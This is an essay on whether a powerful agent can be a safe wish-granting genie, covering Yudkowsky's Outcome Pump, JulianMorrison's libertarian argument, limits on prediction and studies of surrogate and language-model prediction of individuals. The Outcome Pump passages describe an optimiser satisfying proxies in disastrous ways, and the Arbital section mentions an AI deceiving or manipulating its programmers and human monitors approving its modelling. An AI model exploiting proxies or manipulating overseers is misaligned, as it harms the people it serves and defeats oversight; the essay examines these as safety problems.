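# Can a Capable Agent Be a Safe Wish-Granting Genie? Knowing Another Mind's Best Interests

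## The wish-granting genie and the argument that only you are a safe one

The wish-granting genie is a thought experiment about delegation. A wisher asks for something, and a genie, which may be any agent or device, brings about an outcome by means the wisher did not choose. Folk tales use this gap between the request and how it is carried out. King Midas, for example, got exactly the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat. The philosophical question is what a genie would have to be like for wishing to be safe. Here, a genie is safe if the wisher, after coming to understand how it granted a wish, would not regard that way of granting it as a disaster.

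Much of the present discussion goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, published in November 2007. Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the only safe genie is one that shares all of the wisher's judgement criteria, meaning everything that determines how the wisher would rank possible outcomes. On 25 November, a reader with the user name JulianMorrison made a stronger claim in a comment on the post. He wrote that nobody can know your total mind without being it, so the only safe genie is yourself, and he drew a libertarian conclusion from this.

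### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's genie is a mindless, imaginary pocket device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. If its owner connects it to a coin, sets it to reset until the coin lands heads, and tosses the coin once, the owner sees heads. Apart from the time machine, nothing in this breaks the laws of physics, because the Pump only selects among things that could have happened anyway. If the requested outcome is too improbable, the device breaks down before that outcome occurs.

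The owner can also ask for more or less of something by using what Yudkowsky calls a future function, which gives each outcome its own probability of a reset. If an outcome would normally have probability *p* and its reset probability is *r*, the chance of ending up there with the Pump running is proportional to *p* × (1 − *r*). For a fair coin with a reset probability of 99% on heads and 1% on tails, the weights are 0.5 × 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Yudkowsky's other example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. If the reset probability is 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, then $100 gets ten times the boost that $10 gets. Continuing this pattern for larger sums lets the owner aim for a large sum without knowing the largest one available.

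The wisher's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her, but he has the Pump in his pocket. It can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. He holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, and the software identifies the rest of her body. He then sets the future function so that the further she gets from the centre of the building, the lower the chance of a reset. When he presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly carrying it away from the centre of the building.

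How likely such a result is depends on how steeply the future function rises with distance, which the story doesn't discuss. To use invented figures, suppose that without the device, a rescue that leaves the mother 30 metres from the centre is a hundred times likelier than an explosion that throws her 150 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to distance, the explosion gets five times the boost, and the rescue is still twenty times likelier. If the chance rises with the fourth power of distance, the explosion gets 625 times the boost and becomes about six times likelier than the rescue. The wish is the same in both cases, but the more strongly the device favours high scores, the more likely it is to produce a freakish outcome that scores higher than an ordinary, decent one.

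The Pump has a safety feature called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function includes a reset probability of nearly 1 for any outcome in which the user presses it, so the Pump should steer away from whatever would upset the user enough to do so. In the story, the wisher reaches for the button, but a flaming beam drops out of the sky and flattens him before he can press it. The reset makes outcomes in which he is horrified and presses the button very unlikely, but it doesn't affect outcomes in which he is horrified and can't press it. Pressing the button is a proxy for regret, just as distance from the building was a proxy for rescue.

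One reader suggested reversing the button, so that the Pump would assume the user regretted the outcome unless he typed a long password to say he was satisfied. The reader conceded that the Pump might then rewire the user's brain to hate his mother, though he thought this far less likely than a proper rescue. He may have been right about the odds for this wish, since the Pump does give more weight to likelier routes. Another reader proposed asking for any path that ends with the user saying thank you, provided nobody had coerced him. The reply was that defining "coercion" is itself an endless job. For instance, a ban on touching the user's brain would still permit a very powerful argument that he never wanted his mother to live.

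### Why patching the wish does not help

The obvious fix is to forbid the explosion with a clause that gives a reset probability near 1 to any outcome in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. The wisher's mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He can forbid that too. Yudkowsky opens the post with an extract from the Open-Source Wish Project, an attempt to draft wishes without loopholes, whose wish for immortality (version 1.1) includes clauses on the number of consecutive days of illness allowed. He then imagines the project's version for the burning building, which defines "mother" and rules out explosions, crumbling walls (without walls, the building has no boundary for her to be inside), and waiting until the fire is over to carry out the corpse.

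The most important part of Yudkowsky's post is his explanation of why patching the wish fails. The wisher rejects blowing up a building with his mother in it because he foresees that she would die and dislikes that, not because his brain stores a sentence saying the plan is bad. Each patch records one such verdict, but a person can leave a building in an enormous number of ways, so a wish made of verdicts would need a giant table with an entry for every one. Yudkowsky compares this to building an adding machine by typing in that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one, and so on forever, or to writing a chess program by storing a move for each possible position. The wish would need to contain whatever produces the verdicts.

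"Get my mother out of the building" sounds like a harmless request because people normally say it to other people. A human rescuer might help or might pretend not to hear, but wouldn't think of blowing up the building. The speaker doesn't think of it either, because people don't consider plans they would find appalling. Yudkowsky's example from real science is group selection, the theory that evolution can favour traits that benefit a population at some cost to its individual members. Some early biologists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, supposed that selection for small populations would produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When experimenters later imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. It is obvious in hindsight that cannibals leave more offspring than animals that restrain their breeding, but the biologists had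 considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

Yudkowsky uses questions to show how much the wish would have to contain. The wisher wants his mother alive and not badly burned. He would rather a firefighter led her out than a giant purple monster seized her, though he would prefer the monster to the fire. A wormhole that dropped her on a desert island would be better than death but worse than having her home among her friends. He would let the family dog die to save her, but would rather not. Would he let a convicted murderer die, and does it matter if the murderer dies trying to save her? Would he give up every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and does the answer change if she has a terminal illness and eighteen months to live? Most people have never considered these questions but would still have some answer to most of them.

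All those answers come from a brain of limited size, so some finite description would generate them. Yudkowsky puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given body of information. For human judgements that length is finite, and he thinks it is large, because people value many things that don't boil down to one thing such as happiness. Hence his best-known line on the subject: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." (In a note of May 2024 he stressed that the claim is about how complex human values are, and not about what a superintelligence could understand.)

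The argument for that line is that nobody can tell in advance which of their values a genie's chosen method will affect. It is a good argument, but how widely it applies depends on the genie. The wisher has to mention a fondness for Bach only if the genie could get the mother out in a way that destroys every copy of the fugue, and a stairlift could not. For a device with few options, a short wish may cover everything the device could damage. Yudkowsky's own examples involve genies with more and more options. A stronger genie could increase the mother's distance from the building with a nuclear weapon, a still stronger one by flinging her out of the Solar System, and a cleverer one by something no human would think of, just as no chimpanzee would think of the nuclear weapon. The claim that a safe wish must include an entire morality is about genies as capable as these.

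Several readers looked for a short wish that could stand in for the long one. "I wish for a genie that shares all my judgement criteria" seems to do it in a dozen words or fewer. Another reader replied that a genie could grant this by picking any genie and altering the wisher's criteria to match. A third added that the most efficient method was probably to kill the wisher and hand back an inanimate object. These replies are jokes, but they illustrate a real difficulty. A short wish works only if the listener already interprets it as the speaker meant, and the Outcome Pump, with its scanners and its photograph, cannot interpret wishes that way.

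### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds. One can safely say to the first kind, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". No wish is safe with the second kind, which includes the Outcome Pump. The third kind isn't very powerful or intelligent, so safety is hardly an issue. On this view, a genie that shares the standards that led the wisher to make the wish doesn't need to be told anything, and no wording will make the wish safe if the genie doesn't share them.

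The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" more narrowly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarizes it, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue possibly long-range aims. Bostrom sees only a fine line between genie and sovereign. Since each type could more or less imitate the others, they differ in how people try to keep control rather than in what the machine could ultimately do.

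Commenting on Yudkowsky's post on LessWrong in October 2015, the user anon85 objected to its division of genies into three kinds. The post lists the three kinds, anon85 argued, but then gives a single example of one unsafe genie and extrapolates to all the rest. It is easy to imagine others, such as a genie that doesn't know what the wisher wants but provides it when asked. Anon85 gave an example: "when I was 5 years old, my mom was such a genie". Telling her to do whatever he ought to wish for would have got him the wrong flavour of ice cream, so naming the flavour was strictly better. Anon85 added that fiction has plenty of genies that are safe if, and only if, the wisher words the wish carefully enough.

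In the thread, anon85's opponent answered that the wrong ice cream is not a safety problem, that a mother is neither very powerful nor superintelligent and so belongs with the weak genies, and that a genie safe only for careful speakers isn't safe. anon85 replied that the claim had become true by definition, because if "safe" means safe whatever the speaker says, every powerful genie either is safe in that sense or is not.

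On the logic anon85 is right. The Outcome Pump proves that there could be a genie for which wording is hopeless, and it doesn't prove that every powerful genie must be either like that or a perfect match for the wisher. He went too far, though, in saying that the post contains no arguments. It contains one against careful wording, the argument about the ever-growing table, and this applies to any genie that searches widely and has none of the wisher's standards to begin with. What it leaves untouched is the ground in between, where a genie has most of those standards, or has them roughly. One of the earliest commenters had already pointed there. He proposed looking for "nearly safe" genies, such as one that adopts the moral code of a randomly chosen living human before each decision, and suspected that they far outnumber the perfectly safe ones. (Another reader, Anna Salamon, wondered whether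 even a perfect match would be safe.)

An unsafe wish can still be worth making. One reader wrote that if his own mother were in the fire and he had no other way to reach her, he hoped he would use the Pump, since she was going to die anyway and it offered some chance of a good result. Someone else answered that with a machine much cleverer than people, the possible losses are almost unlimited and the odds are very hard to work out. Both can be right, because a person wishing on the cleverer machine has far more to lose.

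### Morrison's six steps

Morrison's comment takes Yudkowsky's conclusion and pushes it towards politics. Set out in order, with one premise supplied, it runs as follows.

1. Nobody can know your total mind without being it.
2. A safe genie must know your total mind.
3. So the only safe genie is yourself.
4. So nobody but you can define your best interests.
5. So nobody can define the best interests of the public, except through the actions that its members individually choose.
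6. From this, libertarianism follows.

A person's total mind is all of their beliefs, values, dispositions and experiences, including those they could not report. Their best interests are what is good for them, which may differ from what they ask for, choose or currently want. Libertarianism is the political view that people should be free to run their own lives and that governments should do very little to direct them.

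Morrison called the argument "just an aside" and added a smiley, so it would be unfair to treat it as finished philosophy. But many people who have never heard of the Outcome Pump believe some of the argument's steps, particularly the one about best interests, so the basis for each step is worth examining.

The second premise, that a safe genie must know your total mind, appears nowhere in the comment. Morrison evidently adapted it from the post, where Yudkowsky required the genie to *share* the wisher's standards. Morrison's inference instead requires the genie to *know* the wisher's mind, and an agent can do either without the other. A good confidence trickster knows his victim's standards in detail without sharing them. People also apply their own standards without being able to list them, so it seems possible to have standards without knowing much about them.

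The fourth step also has a gap. Morrison says only that it is "easy to see" from what went before. That is true if one assumes that defining a person's best interests requires knowledge of their total mind, but he gives no reason to assume this. A dentist can say that a filling would be good for a patient while knowing almost nothing about the patient's mind. Perhaps dentistry is a special case and choosing a career or husband is more typical, but Morrison would need to argue that.

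The argument also has a small gap before step 3. If a safe genie must know your mind, and only a being identical with your mind can know it, then nobody else is a safe genie for you. It doesn't follow that *you* are one. That would follow only if being a mind meant knowing it, including the parts you can't report, and if that knowledge were enough to keep you out of trouble. "The only safe genie is yourself" might mean only that there is at most one candidate.

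### Where the steps could fail

Four of the expressions in the argument have two senses each, and whether a step holds can depend on which sense is in play.

Knowing a mind can mean knowing it completely or knowing it well enough for the job. The first premise is most plausible if it means complete knowledge, which is very hard to have of someone else, but it's less clear that a genie needs that much. One of the commenters beneath Yudkowsky's post imagined wishing for a long life from a genie that has to choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The genie might well get his preference wrong, but he would barely mind, because a choice that close matters little to him. He would mind very much if the genie made him immortal by turning him into a fungal colony, and the genie could guess that without knowing his whole mind. If mistakes generally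 fall where they matter least, partial knowledge could be enough. Other commenters were less hopeful. How a person interprets their own wish may vary with how they slept or the order in which they are asked questions, and large parts of that interpretation may not exist until somebody asks. One of them said that to predict all of that, the genie would need a model of the wisher so exact that it did "all the work of being you", which is close to Morrison's own thought.

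"Safe" can mean faultless or merely free of disaster, and the meaning must stay the same throughout the argument. If a safe genie never does anything the wisher would have wanted done differently, then it plausibly does need to know everything, since any ignorance might lead to a mistake, even one as minor as the wrong flavour of ice cream. But it is hard to see how you could meet that standard as your own genie, given how often people regret their choices. You are more likely to qualify if a safe genie only has to avoid disaster, but somebody else might then qualify too. The premise that a safe genie must know your total mind would then need its own argument, and Yudkowsky's point about unpredictable paths would be the natural one to offer.

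"Define" matters most for the political half, because defining someone's best interests can mean describing them or deciding what they are. The early steps concern only knowledge, so at most they could show that nobody else can describe your interests correctly. Libertarians care about who has the final say, which is a separate question. An old friend may see accurately that a man's engagement is a mistake and still have no right to call it off, while a court may have the right to decide what happens to a child the judge met an hour ago. To get from the claim about knowledge to the claim about authority, Morrison would need a further principle, such as that nobody may decide what they cannot fully know, and that principle would have to be reconciled with the court's right to decide for the child.

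The step about the public has the same double meaning. One commenter had known a group of young merchants who wanted to revive their shopping district. They secured public money for lighting, landscaping and a fountain. The work took about three years, and then their landlords raised the rents and the merchants had to move out. Everyone in this story acted by choice, except perhaps the taxpayers. If individually chosen actions *decide* the public's interests, then nobody was entitled to overrule any of these people, which is a recognisable libertarian position. If those actions *describe* the public's interests, it is hard to say what they describe, since the merchants' own campaign led to the loss of their shops.

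Finally, "yourself" may mean the one who chooses or the one who carries out the wish. Morrison's sentence is about a genie, so strictly it should mean the second, and the only safe way to get a thing done would be to do it yourself. That would rule out most of what people want genies for, and it wouldn't help a man in a wheelchair outside a burning building. When Morrison goes on to "individually chosen actions", though, he seems to mean the chooser, who can leave the work to others. The problem with that reading is that the wisher in Yudkowsky's story did choose. He picked the photograph, set the future function and pressed Enter himself, and he left the Pump to determine only how his mother would get out.

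## Whether one agent can know another's whole mind

Morrison's argument starts from the premise that nobody can know your total mind without being it. If somebody else could know it, there would be a second candidate for the safe genie, and the later steps would lose their support. The argument therefore depends heavily on what "know" means, and people use "knowing someone's mind" for at least three different things.

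### Predicting, describing and experiencing

Knowing another person's mind can mean three things. You can know what he will do, as a woman married for forty years may know, without any theory of her husband's brain, that he will order the fish. You could also, in principle, have a description of him so complete that everything he thinks and does follows from it. And you could know what it is like to be him. Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, an essay on free will, separates the last two by who has access to them. Anyone with good enough instruments could measure the states of a person's neurons, but conscious states get their meaning from the inside: "It is only me who knows what it is like to be myself."

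An agent can have one of these without the others. The wife predicts without a description, and a being with a complete description might still fail to predict, because working out what follows from a description can be very hard. The physicist David Wolpert gives an example in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). If someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells you the product, the two primes follow logically from it, but Wolpert calls it absurd to say that you know them. Neither prediction nor description seems to supply experience. A doctor can know everything about a patient's kidney stone and predict exactly how the patient will behave without ever having had one.

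Morrison's premise is most convincing when it is about experience. A person's total mind includes their experiences, and if the only way to know an experience is to have it, then knowing all of someone's experiences comes close to being them. Even then, it may not be the same as being them. A perfect duplicate would know what the person's life had been like up to the moment of copying, but would be in a different place and so arguably be someone else. But on this reading, step 2, which requires a safe genie to know your total mind, looks weak. The doctor doesn't need to have felt the pain to know that the patient would call it a disaster to be left in it. A genie needs to know how the wisher would judge each way of granting the wish, and an outsider can predict or derive that. The rest of the case for the premise therefore depends on whether an outsider could get a good enough description,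 or good enough predictions.

### Finite does not mean obtainable

Yudkowsky argues that some finite description would generate all of a person's judgements. This partly answers Morrison, because someone could in principle write that description down outside the person's head. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks a mind is infinite, but it doesn't explain how a genie could get the description.

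The genie could try to learn someone's judgements by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of those judgements takes a million bits, about as much text as a novella. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible descriptions of that length, and each answer can at best halve the number remaining. The genie therefore needs at least a million answers, which would take nearly six months at one every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day. If the description takes a billion bits, the questioning would last more than four centuries. The wisher would die before it finished, and their judgements would change before then.

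These figures exaggerate the difficulty in some ways. People resemble one another, so a genie that already knows a great deal about humans has to find out only how this wisher differs from the rest. A spoken answer also carries far more than one bit. But the figures don't account for the difficulty of choosing the right questions, and the wisher has never thought about most of the situations a powerful genie might bring about.

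The other way would be to read the description directly from the brain. In 1960 the British brain scientist Donald MacKay thought that researchers had "a tiny fraction of one per cent" of what they would like to know about the brain. They know far more now, though nobody has yet taken a complete description from a living person. Better instruments would never entirely remove some obstacles. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) points out that a finite system can't measure the state of the world with perfect accuracy or store a quantity whose decimal expansion never ends. These obstacles would defeat a genie that had to be exact, but they matter less to one that only has to know whether the wisher would object to being blown up.

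No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity either, but a genie doesn't particularly need the shortest description. A long, clumsy one would do if it led the genie to the right verdicts.

### Roko's genie and Morrison's answer

In 2010 another commenter, Roko, offered Morrison the counterexample of a genie that knows what everyone would do but has no experiences, and so is plainly not the wisher. Morrison answered that the genie would be safe if it were "CEV done right". CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

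This is a large concession, because the original comment had said that the only safe genie is yourself, and Roko's genie is a possible safe genie that isn't you. Morrison could have defended the claim by saying that Roko's genie doesn't really know your mind because it lacks your experiences. He would then have had to explain why that made it dangerous, and he didn't try. He accepted in effect that knowledge from the outside could be enough, which leaves the first premise either false, if knowing means predicting, or irrelevant, if it means experiencing.

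He did attach a condition, though: "CEV done right", which concerns what the genie does with its knowledge. He didn't say that the genie would be safe because it knew what everyone would do, and the same knowledge would be very useful to a blackmailer. Working out what people want from what they would do is a separate problem.

The concession also affects the political argument. If knowing another person's whole mind is impossible in principle, no government could ever know its citizens' interests well enough to act on them, and the libertarian conclusion would always hold. If it is possible but nobody has done it yet, the conclusion holds only until somebody does. Morrison could still reasonably say that no existing government is anything like Roko's genie.

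### When the model is itself a person

A defender of the premise could take the concession back by arguing that Roko's genie may be impossible, because anything that knew in enough detail what you would do would have to contain something that thinks and feels as you do.

Suppose the genie wants to know whether the wisher would regard being trapped in a burning building as a disaster, and the only way to find out is to run a detailed model of the wisher through a fire. If the model reproduces everything in the wisher's brain that matters to thought and feeling, it may well be frightened and in pain. The genie then records the result and deletes the model. Arbital, a reference site on building safe AI, lists sapient models of humans among the difficulties facing an advanced AI, under the name "mindcrime". If such models are people, then the genie's knowledge of the wisher's mind comes from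 a separate person who is nearly identical to the wisher.

The worry depends on two assumptions. The first is that running the right computation is enough to produce experience, which philosophers dispute. If it isn't, Roko's genie could model everyone in complete detail without hurting anyone. The second is that accurate prediction requires that much detail. Fink considers the possibility that the processes in a deliberating brain are irreducible, so that no calculation can reach the decision before the brain does. He finds this implausible in general but conceivable as an exception. The forty-year marriage is evidence for his view. The wife doesn't simulate her husband's whole mind to know about the fish, and if such shortcuts are common, a genie could learn a lot from models much too crude to suffer.

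To address this worry, a designer might forbid the genie from modeling people in detail. Arbital calls this a behaviorist genie, after the psychologists who thought it disreputable to talk about what goes on inside the head. It could understand material objects and technology without limit, but it could model minds only with a list of approved, simple models. Besides avoiding mindcrime, such a genie would find it harder to deceive or manipulate its programmers, since skilled manipulation requires a good model of the victim. Arbital's page describes this as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build and still leave it able to do something important.

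Enforcing the ban would be difficult. The designers would need a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies a computation as definitely not a person. The test would have to resist loopholes and still let through enough harmless computations for the AI to work at all. The genie would also need to notice every time it was modelling a human, including when it modelled something that humans partly affect, which includes most things on the Earth's surface. The designers could instead use a simpler AI whose algorithms people fully understand, and have human monitors approve each new subject before the AI models it. According to Arbital's page, this becomes hard to keep up if the AI asks to model a new human subject every second. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, commented there that the whole idea was too improbable to deserve attention until more urgent work ran out.

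The behaviorist genie is nearly the opposite of what Morrison asked for, because its ignorance of minds is meant to make it safer. Both ideas can make sense because they concern different dangers. Ignorance protects the wisher from a genie that would use its knowledge against them, but it doesn't help the wisher whose mother is in the fire, who needs the genie to understand that being thrown clear by an explosion is not a rescue. A behaviorist genie might learn from its approved models that explosions kill people and that people prefer to live. It would struggle to work out how the mother would feel about the desert island, and Arbital's page concedes that the restriction rules out several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value.

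### A question that no predictor can answer

Some mathematical results seem to support Morrison more directly, because they show that no predictor, however powerful, can predict everything. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved such a limit for any device that observes, predicts or remembers anything about the universe it is part of.

He defines a device as a pair of functions on *U*, the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup function *X* gives, for each history *u*, how the device starts out, including its program, its data and the question it faces. The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(*u*) be some fact about the history, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup *x* guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal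 to γ?". In symbols, whenever *X*(*u*) = *x*, *Y*(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 otherwise. A weather forecaster infers the noon sky if one setup makes it answer "Will it be cloudy?" correctly in every history with that setup, and another does the same for "Will it be clear?".

Every device has some two-valued fact that it doesn't infer. One such fact is the device's own answer, *Y*. To infer *Y*, the device would need a setup under which it correctly answered "Is *Y* equal to −1?". Its answer would then have to be 1 (yes) exactly when it was −1 (no), which is impossible. Likewise, nobody can correctly answer "Are you about to answer no?" with a yes or a no.

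Wolpert calls the proof almost trivial and thinks the interest lies in its consequences. The result doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power. It holds even if someone loads the correct answer into the device beforehand, because the device still has to give its own conclusion and the question is about that conclusion. The question doesn't have to look self-referential. For example, the states of the world in which the device answers yes at eleven o'clock will have turned into some set of states by noon. "Will the world at noon be outside that set?" sounds like a question about the future, but the device's answer at eleven is bound to be wrong.

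A contrary person creates the same situation without any mathematics. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a voter in a referendum who can choose 0 or 1, and a predictor who must write down the choice beforehand. The voter sees the prediction and always does the opposite, so writing 0 makes the voter choose 1, and writing 1 makes the voter choose 0. A correct prediction *P* would have to satisfy *P* = not-*P*, which is impossible.

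Rummens and Cuypers don't take the paradox itself as evidence of human freedom. A computer programmed to output 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would defeat the predictor just as well. The predictor doesn't lack any knowledge either. Suppose everyone knows that it writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then everyone, including the predictor, knows that the voter will choose 1. But the predictor can't write 1 on the slip, because writing it would make the prediction false.

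### MacKay on predictions you would be wrong to believe

MacKay reached a similar conclusion from the study of the brain. In 1960 he published an argument that free choices are "logically indeterminate", and he gave a short version of it in *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960), a talk to a Christian audience. He asks his listeners to grant that the brain is a mechanism and that a super-scientist can calculate what it is about to do. The scientist writes a description of your brain on paper and shows it to you, and MacKay asks whether you would be right to believe it.

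If the description covers the part of your brain that runs your metabolism, believing it makes no difference. If it covers the part that controls your breathing, the excitement of reading it might change your breathing a little, but the scientist can calculate that effect in advance and write down a figure that will be correct once you read it. But if the description covers the part of your brain that takes in the description, believing it would change the state of that part and make the description out of date, whatever the scientist wrote. The scientist can therefore have a description that is valid for him as long as he keeps it to himself, but that you would be wrong to believe. MacKay concluded that such a description isn't simply "the truth" about you, since anyone would be right to believe the truth.

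Fink objects that MacKay gives up too early. A prediction that accounts for its own effects may exist for choices as well as for breathing, and if it does, the person can learn it without making it false. Wolpert similarly objects to a claim in the earlier literature that no prediction can account for the effect of someone learning it. He says control theory, the engineering of systems that respond to their own measurements, refutes this claim.

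Both sides are partly right, because only some predictions stay true once the person they describe has read them. Suppose that someone who reads a predicted breathing rate of *p* then breathes 9 + *p*/2 times a minute. A prediction of 12 will be wrong, because the person will breathe 15 times a minute, but a prediction of 18 will be right, since 9 + 18/2 is 18. At least one such self-fulfilling prediction always exists when the quantity can vary smoothly within limits and the person's response varies smoothly with the prediction. A yes-or-no choice may have none. Someone shown a prediction of their choice might choose yes regardless, choose no regardless, do what was predicted, or do the opposite. In the first three cases, the scientist can reveal a prediction that stays true, but if the person does the opposite, any prediction they are shown will be false.

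### What a silent observer can still do

All of these arguments rule out a *guaranteed* correct answer when the prediction can affect what is being predicted. They don't apply to an observer who keeps the prediction private, as their proponents accept. MacKay grants that the scientist's description can be valid while he keeps it to himself. Rummens and Cuypers accept that an external observer of a deterministic universe could in principle foresee all of it, and deny only that a predictor inside the universe could do the same. For Wolpert, the question that defeats one device may be easy for another, and he proves that for any given fact there is some possible device that infers it. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that the paradox has any bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

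Wolpert has a second theorem that matters more for a genie and a wisher. Two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if they are independent, meaning that however one is set up, the other can still be set up in any way. So a genie and a wisher who are independent in this sense can't both be certain to predict what the other will think. The theorem does allow prediction in one direction, so it doesn't rule out a genie that foresees all the wisher's answers. The wisher then couldn't do the same to the genie, which may worry some wishers.

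Unlike a silent observer, a genie acts on its predictions, and the wisher can see what it does. If it brings her tea because it has predicted that she will want tea, she can tell what it predicted, and a sufficiently contrary wisher will ask for coffee. This limit is real but narrow, since most people who want tea still want it when it arrives. A safe genie also has to predict whether the wisher would regard its way of granting the wish as a disaster, which is different from predicting her next choice. Only a very perverse person would call the rescue of their mother a disaster because the genie had expected them to be pleased.

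A predictor can be right most of the time even if some people deliberately defy its predictions. If a wisher defies one in twenty of the predictions a genie reveals and goes along with the rest, the genie is right 95% of the time. The theorems rule out certainty, but experiments are needed to find out how close any predictor comes to it in practice.

### How well relatives predict patients

Medicine has the longest record of trying to predict another person's choices when the stakes are high. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. This rule is called substituted judgement. The surrogate has to know the patient's mind well enough to predict one decision, which is a narrower task than knowing a whole mind, which Morrison thought nobody could do.

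In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of how well surrogates predict what patients would want. Researchers can't find out what an unconscious patient wants, so the studies used hypothetical cases. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or resuscitation if, for example, a stroke had left them in a coma. Their surrogates, questioned separately, predicted the patients' answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a later article by the same team, the review covered 16 studies with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate, and 19,526 paired responses. More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or prolong the patient's life.

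In the review, surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), a report on the review for palliative care specialists, put the range across several kinds of scenario at roughly 58% to 70%. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those the law would have appointed by default. The 68% figure has held up reasonably well. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which collects studies that involved patients with impaired thinking or scenarios about it, gives a median of 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%.

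The evidence is mixed on whether earlier discussion makes surrogates more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* notes that the 2006 review found no significant gain. But the dementia collection includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs by Sulmasy, in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs by Matheis-Kraft, in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, suggests that such conversations may make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, though that doesn't mean they do know. In a study of African-American dialysis patients, surrogates agreed with patients about the goals of care at the end of life only 35% of the time, and a surrogate's confidence had little to do with whether they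 agreed.

A high percentage can also be misleading. In a stroke study with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four choices, and surrogates matched patients 76.5% of the time overall. The table compares each result with the score from always naming the answer most patients gave, calculated from the study's counts and overall average.

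| Choice after a stroke | Surrogate matched the patient | Always naming the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomised trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive randomised trial, or the drug | 49% | 58% |

A stranger who knew only what most people want would have beaten the relatives every time. The researchers measured this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. For the drug against no treatment, 195 of the 200 patients and 195 of the 200 surrogates said yes. By chance alone they would have agreed in 0.975² + 0.025² of cases, or about 95.1%. They in fact agreed in 96%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. For the adaptive trial it was −0.02. (Kappa is a harsh measure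 when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because a handful of cases decides it. That excuse isn't available for the adaptive trial, where patients were divided.)

A genie that got one life-or-death decision in three wrong would not be safe by any standard a wisher would accept. But the surrogates did well where almost everyone agrees and badly where people are divided, and another review that the life-story paper cites found that accuracy rises as the scenarios become more extreme. That is roughly what a genie would need if it only had to avoid disasters, since disasters tend to be outcomes that nearly everyone rejects. This pattern doesn't prove that a genie could avoid them, because patients who are divided over a treatment may each care intensely about their own answer, and a wrong guess would then be a serious mistake.

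### Language models as predictors of individuals

None of the surrogate figures accounts for the patients' own inconsistency. If a patient would give a different answer next month, no single prediction can match both answers. Researchers who use language models to imitate individual people have accounted for this inconsistency in their measurements.

The best-known early attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Park and colleagues. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, the models matched about 69% of a person's answers, and the people matched about 81% of their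 own earlier answers. The models were therefore 85% as accurate as the people were at repeating themselves. Models given only a person's demographic details scored about 71% on this relative measure, so the interviews added useful information about the individual, but most of the accuracy was possible without them. The models were less accurate at predicting behaviour in economic games.

The same correction would raise the relatives' score. If, hypothetically, patients repeated their own treatment choices 80% of the time, a surrogate who got 68% right would also be 85% as accurate as the patient. The matching scores wouldn't show that relatives and language models predict equally well, because the questions were quite different and so were the odds of guessing right by chance.

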